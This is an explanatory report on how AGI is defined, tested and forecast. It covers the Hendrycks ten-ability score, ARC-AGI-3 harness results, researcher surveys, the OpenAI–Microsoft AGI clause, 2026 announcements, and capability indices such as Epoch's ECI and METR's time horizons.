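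Goertzel objects that AI lacks originality. He told Musser in September that Astra had no creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. This was already debatable and has since become hard to defend, because models now produce some original work. In October, an Anthropic model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that overturned a standard assumption of computer science. Models are still much weaker at some creative work, as Epoch AI found when it asked them to devise a new training method.

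The hardware argument needs a definition that settles all four choices. A reasonable one is AI that does most computer-based work at least as well as the median person trained for it, at no greater cost and without supervision, and that learns on the job what that person would learn. Current models are this skilled in some fields, including parts of mathematics and programming, but they don't meet the whole definition, mainly because they still need supervision on long tasks and don't retain what they learn. Somebody who drops those two conditions could reasonably say that AGI is here or very close.

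### Whether general intelligence is a coherent target

All these definitions assume that a machine could have general intelligence. Chollet argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, no rule for guessing the third digit of a binary sequence that begins 0, 0 beats chance across all possible sequences, because as many continue with 0 as with 1. A method can do better only if the world has some regularities and the method suits them.

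The real world has regularities, but people are suited to only some of them. Chollet compares the mind to the body. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, a task much like finding one's way on foot, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They are also bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, planning more than a few years ahead, and picturing shapes in four dimensions.

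Intelligence tests can't show that people are general, because psychologists build them from tasks that people can do. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored this research, although *g* is an established definition of general intelligence. One exception is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a psychological model of human abilities to compare AI with a well-educated adult. But *g* describes differences among people. Chollet notes that athletic tests would yield a similar common factor for fitness, which wouldn't show that a fit person can handle every physical task.

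Chollet's argument rules out universal intelligence as a goal, but not human-level AI, which only needs to be as general as people are. He accepts that engineers could build a system that covers the same range of tasks as people and learns them as efficiently. Goertzel also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, but says that some are more general than others.

The human level is still an arbitrary point on a scale with many dimensions, and AI may never match it exactly. In 1997, Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine that could reason like a person would also work without rest, calculate instantly and make copies of itself that didn't need twenty years of schooling.

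The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term in 2026, arguing that a vague word can indicate a clear direction from far away and become ambiguous only up close. A traveller 500 miles from London knows which way to go without knowing exactly where the city begins, but in the suburbs, whether the traveller has arrived depends on which boundary one uses.

Legg forecasts minimal AGI by about 2028 and full AGI three to six years later. When he suggested the term around 2001, minimal AGI was about 27 years away on that forecast, so the gap between minimal and full AGI was at most about a fifth of the wait for minimal AGI. In December 2026, the gap is longer than the time left before minimal AGI. Vagueness about which of the two "AGI" means did little harm while people used the term to choose a line of research, but it causes much more trouble when a forecast, contract or public announcement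 depends on when AGI arrives.

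## How AGI is tested, forecast and declared in practice

Deciding whether a system is AGI requires turning a definition into scored tasks. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, is one of the most detailed attempts. By its definition, an AGI is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the tests that psychologists give to people.

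### A score out of 100

The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of data about which tests the same people tend to do well on. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it and made each worth up to 10 points. They count a system that scores the full 100 as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
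|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
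| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store anything new for later, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The project's website gives scores only for these two models.

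A later model could not raise the total through mathematics, because GPT-5 already has all 10 points for it. The test covers only what an educated adult can do, so a model that proves a famous conjecture gets the same mark.

The total also depends heavily on weighting the abilities equally. If only the first four abilities counted, which cover much of what office workers do at a desk, GPT-5 would score 90. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 and still have a crippling weakness, such as being unable to remember anything it had learned.

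*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so strength in one should not make up for failure in another. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the share of available points a model earned for one ability. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. Lower values of p reduce the score more for weak abilities. GPT-5 scores 49 per cent at p = 0.5, and its score falls to zero as p approaches 0, because the formula then multiplies the ten shares together and one of them is zero.

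This fixes one problem but makes the overall score too sensitive to small changes in abilities scored near zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1 per cent of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its score at p = 0 would have risen from zero to about 39 per cent, while its ordinary average would have risen by 0.1 percentage points. Such large jumps make the measure hard to use for tracking progress. The table of ten scores is more informative than any average of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten.

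Tests designed for people may measure something different when a machine takes them. Someone who can reverse a list of digits in their head can usually follow a complicated argument, which is why a short test reveals a good deal about a person. Nobody has shown that the same connections hold in a language model. A model may also have seen very similar questions in training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to check for this.

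A low score can also exaggerate how much a weakness matters at work. Most of the points GPT-5 lost for speed were on tasks such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse. It passed the speed tests for reading, writing and arithmetic, which matter far more in most jobs.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, but the people judging AI chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. It adds that the definition doesn't settle whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests, because a score of 100 represents somebody who has mastered all ten areas, and many graduates would fall short of that.

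Another disagreement is whether a system should get credit for working around a weakness. A model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without fixing it. They say that rereading becomes expensive and breaks down on work that lasts for days or weeks. An employer might not care how the system remembers, as long as the work gets done. In September 2026, one model received two very different scores because of a similar dispute over how much help with memory a fair test should allow.

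### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the latest puzzle test based on Chollet's work, puts a system into simple games whose rules and goal it must work out for itself. The leading models failed almost completely when the test was new, in spring 2026. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

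ARC Prize set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needed, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

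ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra. They differ because each used a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra plays through a long series of separate requests. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

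| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

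With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored only 62.7 per cent even at the maximum setting. So Astra's main difficulty was retaining what it had worked out. The adapter makes two changes at once, and the scores don't show how much each one contributed. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

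OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave only the 99.9 per cent score. Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) describes 62.7 per cent as closer to the ability of the model alone, and 99.9 per cent as the ability of a complete system that OpenAI has optimised. This is more accurate than Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), which credits the difference to the software around the model. The adapter contains no solutions to the games, and the same model plays them.

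Which number to use depends on the comparison. People who played the games could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so Astra should be able to keep its reasoning too when it is compared with them. When it could, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, which Astra couldn't do.

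The choice of harness can change which company appears to be ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 per cent without.

Both of Astra's scores are consistent with GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage, because the adapter helps a model remember its reasoning within one game, and the test doesn't require the model to carry lessons from one game to the next.

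ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it said the same about Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could win, and admits it was wrong. Another reason for caution is that a specialised system can evidently do well on these games without being able to do much else. Tufa Labs won the annual ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can run offline, according to Faisal.

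ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It describes its tests as measuring what still separates AI from people. A test that AI has mastered can no longer measure that, so releasing a harder one fits this purpose, though sceptics may call it moving the goalposts.

### What forecasters are asked to predict

Forecasts have the same difficulty with definitions, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how large the effect of this can be. AI Impacts, Grace's research project, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

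The survey asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, chosen at random, when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

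| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two medians are 69 years apart, although their targets are nearly the same. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, or nearly every one. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

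The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between the two groups. More likely, the questions made people imagine different things. Those who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and it is easy to think of reasons why a surgeon would be hard to replace. "Every task" is more abstract and brings fewer obstacles to mind. Researchers' forecasts had also changed a lot in a year, from medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

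So a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reports the answers to one wording of one question. Asking the same question every few years can still show whether researchers have become more or less optimistic, and under both wordings they came to expect automation sooner. But the gap between the answers to the two wordings is strong evidence that most respondents had no settled date in mind.

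Forecasting websites try to avoid the problem by listing exact criteria. Metaculus, where anyone can submit a probability, has a long-running question about the first "general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass four tests:

- It must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to catch it out.
- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must assemble a complicated model car.
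- It must average at least 90 per cent on a broad set of exam questions that Hendrycks and others compiled, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
- It must solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

These criteria leave much less room for argument afterwards, but they can also make the date depend on something that few people mean by AGI. A system that did every office job perfectly would fail if robot hands remained clumsy, or if its developer had trained it never to pretend to be human. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which drops the model car but requires the system to learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster who treats either date as the arrival of AGI is accepting all of that question's criteria as the definition of AGI.

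By 2026 the best-known forecasts came from people who run AI companies, and each had his own target. Huxiu reports that in late August Altman told Time magazine that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at about the same time that the company had covered 80 per cent of the distance. Amodei, who avoids the term AGI, expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Huxiu, he means AI that is at least as good as leading experts in most important fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

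| Source | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Legg | The cognitive tasks that most people can do | 50% by 2028 |
| Amodei | Expert ability in most important fields | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Altman | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
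| Altman and Pachocki | An autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because their targets differ. The survey's target includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while Legg's minimal AGI requires neither. But Amodei gives an earlier date than Legg for a much more demanding target, so the two must also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Altman's forecast is the hardest to check because it concerns an unreleased system and he decides whether it qualifies.

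### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave AGI a legal meaning. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wanted to raise money without handing its most important technology to an investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered Microsoft a licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Huxiu explains that if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have no right to what came after. Microsoft could profit until then, and the non-profit that controlled OpenAI would keep AGI for the benefit of humanity.

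The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. That wording may be adequate for a statement of purpose, but in a contract it makes a lawsuit more likely, because each side can measure "most" work in its own way.

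Under a 2023 agreement, AGI also had to be able to earn the maximum profits to which early investors were entitled, about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report by The Information cited by The Decoder. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029. The threshold protected the investors by preventing OpenAI from using a capable but unprofitable model to end their rights before they had a chance of being repaid.

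The financial threshold makes little sense as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The threshold wasn't a perfectly clear financial test either, because it depended on what a system was *able* to earn, which people could dispute long before the money arrived.

The clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would achieve it. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

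In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary business. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The agreement also reduced what depended on the answer. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Three things still hung on the panel:

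- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its position as the only cloud company to offer direct access to OpenAI's models for other firms' software, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The panel therefore protected Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, but OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare early. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in yearly revenue, convincing the panel a year sooner would have saved it $10 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. Without published criteria, the argument over how to define AGI would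 take place in private.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. They then replaced the arrangement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

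| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then a panel | Exclusivity, revenue share, research methods |
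| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

The new terms let both companies plan ahead. OpenAI could sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off its payments. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to write a workable definition of AGI, but after trying for seven years they used calendar dates instead.

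### The announcements of September 2026

Four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI's president, Brockman, came close to declaring AGI. At the launch of Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He stressed how fast Astra could use a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took those words as a claim about history and not a test result.

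When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, Huxiu reports. He was more direct in an interview, saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On a podcast at about the same time, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and irrelevant marketing.

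Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further three days after the launch and wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Huxiu, he had said in 2024 that AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost any exam written for people, and in March 2026 that he thought AGI had already been reached.

Both companies gain from an early declaration. The phrase "the AGI era" makes a product launch sound historic, which helps OpenAI attract customers, staff and investors. Huang's message mentioned the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and the next ones about to come into use. It implied that buying more computing power produces AGI, a version of the hardware argument that helps Nvidia sell chips. These interests don't make Huang or Brockman wrong, but neither man is a neutral judge. While the clause was in force, a declaration by OpenAI could have started a dispute with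 its largest partner. By September a declaration carried little risk, though there is no evidence that this is why Brockman spoke when he did.

Others benefit from a late declaration of AGI, as Microsoft did until April 2026. Developers who fear regulation may now benefit too, because lawmakers could quote a company's own announcement to argue for restricting advanced AI. Public sceptics also have reputations at stake.

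The AGI Society, which represents researchers who have worked on general AI since long before the current boom, replied a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a level of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to one in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra had not taken many of these tests, and the society notes that researchers have never agreed on one that would settle whether a system is AGI.

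The society also points out that if a company has one system that finds proofs and another that plays unfamiliar games, its technology is impressive, but that doesn't show that any single system is general. Within days of the launch, for example, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form that a computer could check.

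OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, went largely untested. OpenAI had built a benchmark, GDPval, to compare AI with professionals on tasks from their jobs, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that it released no GDPval result for Astra. Brockman instead publicised the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark closer to Chollet's definition.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a single failure would show only that Astra doesn't match people at everything, which most definitions of AGI don't require. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim.

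Marcus (2026) responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated because it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He didn't accept that its ARC-AGI-3 score proved it was AGI. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had been able to try it early while sceptics had not.

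When Huang made his claim, Marcus pointed to a test that he had already agreed on with an opponent. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making anything up.
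4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
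10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. One strength of the list is that a believer and a sceptic chose it together before either knew the result. Four of the tasks are among the five Marcus proposed in 2022. He left out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so an AI doesn't need a robot body.

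However, the standard is well above the ordinary human level. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, and a system must complete at least one of them to reach eight. Hardly any person could do that and also write flawless software, draft legal briefs and formalise proofs. A system could therefore fail this test and still be as general as a person. If it passed, that would be convincing evidence that it exceeds most definitions of AGI.

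AI has made very uneven progress on the list. It can translate long proofs into checkable form, and ARC-AGI-3 is a fair approximation of the video-game task. Of the three tasks that call for prize-winning work, AI has the strongest case in scientific discovery, since it has already produced major results in computer science. Judges must decide whether any of those results is worthy of a Nobel Prize, and how good a novel or screenplay is.

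The two men also bet on the outcome. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 per cent. A panel of judges will decide who pays.

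## Whether human-level abilities arrive one domain at a time

AI could reach the human level in two ways. One general ability might improve and bring every skill up with it, so that machines overtake people at nearly everything within a few years. Or separate abilities might pass the human level at different times, with mathematics decades ahead of cooking. Forecasting AGI makes more sense in the first case, because in the second there may be no single event to forecast. The hardware argument also seems to favour the first case, since it sets one threshold, the computing power of a brain. But Moravec himself expected machines to take over human skills one after another.

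### Moravec's landscape

In his 1998 paper, Moravec imagined human skills as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, like rising water. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when machines replaced human calculators, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

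In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that engineers found it fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it inefficiently, which is why it feels hard.

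He estimates that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction a second, while a computer would need 10¹⁴ instructions a second to match everything the brain does. Computers that double in capacity every 18 months would take about 70 years to get from the first figure to the second. With steady growth in computing power, human-level abilities would therefore arrive one after another over decades, even if the programs were always ready.

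The flood metaphor is compatible with a single general ability. The water level is the same everywhere, and skills go under at different times because some are harder for machines and sit on higher ground. If abilities were instead separate, the water would stand at different levels in different valleys, and progress in mathematics would be little help in predicting when robots will learn to cook.

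Abilities have arrived in an order that fits the map only loosely. Neural networks matched people on a standard image-classification test in 2015, years before any AI could reliably solve school math word problems. Fluent conversation, which is surely part of social interaction, came before AI could prove difficult theorems. Hand-eye coordination is still among the hardest abilities for AI to match, as Moravec expected.

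In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general capability might come as a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. AI could also do more and more of the work of developing new services. A collection that could supply any service people wanted, including new ones, would be as general as AGI, even though no single system in it would be.

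Since then, developers have found it efficient to train one model on almost everything, so the same model now translates, programs and drafts contracts. That counts against Drexler's picture. But companies still use separate systems for driving cars, and they often divide a large project among several models or copies of one model. Nobody yet knows how many services a single model can replace.

### One scale for many tests

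The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure a model's overall ability with a single number. A simple average of test scores would be misleading, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI handles the missing scores with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

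Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50 per cent. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, without using release dates or training compute. It then rescales the capability values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

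Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can behave very differently. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, an early version of Chollet's puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

On a scale of overall capability, a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the increase takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. The same steady improvement can therefore look sudden on one test and slow on another.

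Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the main evidence for a common factor. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank in a different category nearly as well as it predicts its rank within the same category.

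This is good evidence that models improve broadly, but weaker evidence that one underlying ability causes the improvement. Newer models usually have more compute, better data and better training, so they beat older ones at most tasks. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary also correlate strongly because both increase with age, though neither causes the other.

A correlation between ranks also doesn't measure how far each skill is from the human level. Suppose three successive models score 80, 90 and 99 per cent in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 per cent at household robotics. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the correlation is perfect, even though the latest model has nearly mastered the mathematics test and still fails almost all of the robotics test. Skills can therefore be strongly correlated and still reach the human level decades apart.

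### What a single number hides

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that no single number can capture a model's capabilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the paper's formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence that the two companies had optimised for different things.

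The index also has no human level, because Epoch AI fits it only to the scores of AI models. Equal gains in points don't always mean equal gains in ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. In both cases, the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions. The essay adds that people design benchmarks partly around what current models can do, so an index built from them is a distorted measure of general capability.

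GPT-6 Astra is an example of how an average score can hide differences between domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall ECI at its launch, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 on a separate index for mathematics, but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

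If those two indices are comparable, Astra's mathematics was six points ahead of its software engineering. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress, so the gap was small. The two domains are also unusually similar, because a computer can check much of the work in both.

A different mixture of tests can change which model comes first. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61 on a general index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable 5.1. Epoch AI had put Astra ahead. The two organisations agreed that Fable 5.1 was better at programming.

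Individual scores vary much more, but they are hard to compare. Astra got 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to 李's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (2026). OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. Most people would score close to zero on Tier 4, while many office workers could do much of what OSWorld requires, so the 25-point gap does not show how far Astra was from the human level in either domain. Without human scores on both tests, the percentages mainly reflect how hard the designers made the tests.

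### Time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid part of this problem by using human working time as the unit. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success.

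METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume, and that a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, had uneven abilities even within software. It didn't have a 50% chance of solving every task of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

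METR's curve has a simple form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which requires halving the task's length ln(4) / 0.6, or 2.3, times from h, to about a fifth of h.

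Toby Ord has suggested another curve. If a long task consists of many steps and the AI has the same chance of failing at each, success falls exponentially with length, and p = 0.5^(t/h). Applying both curves to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for the best public models gives:

| Success required | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Ord's curve |
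|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 98% | 18 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

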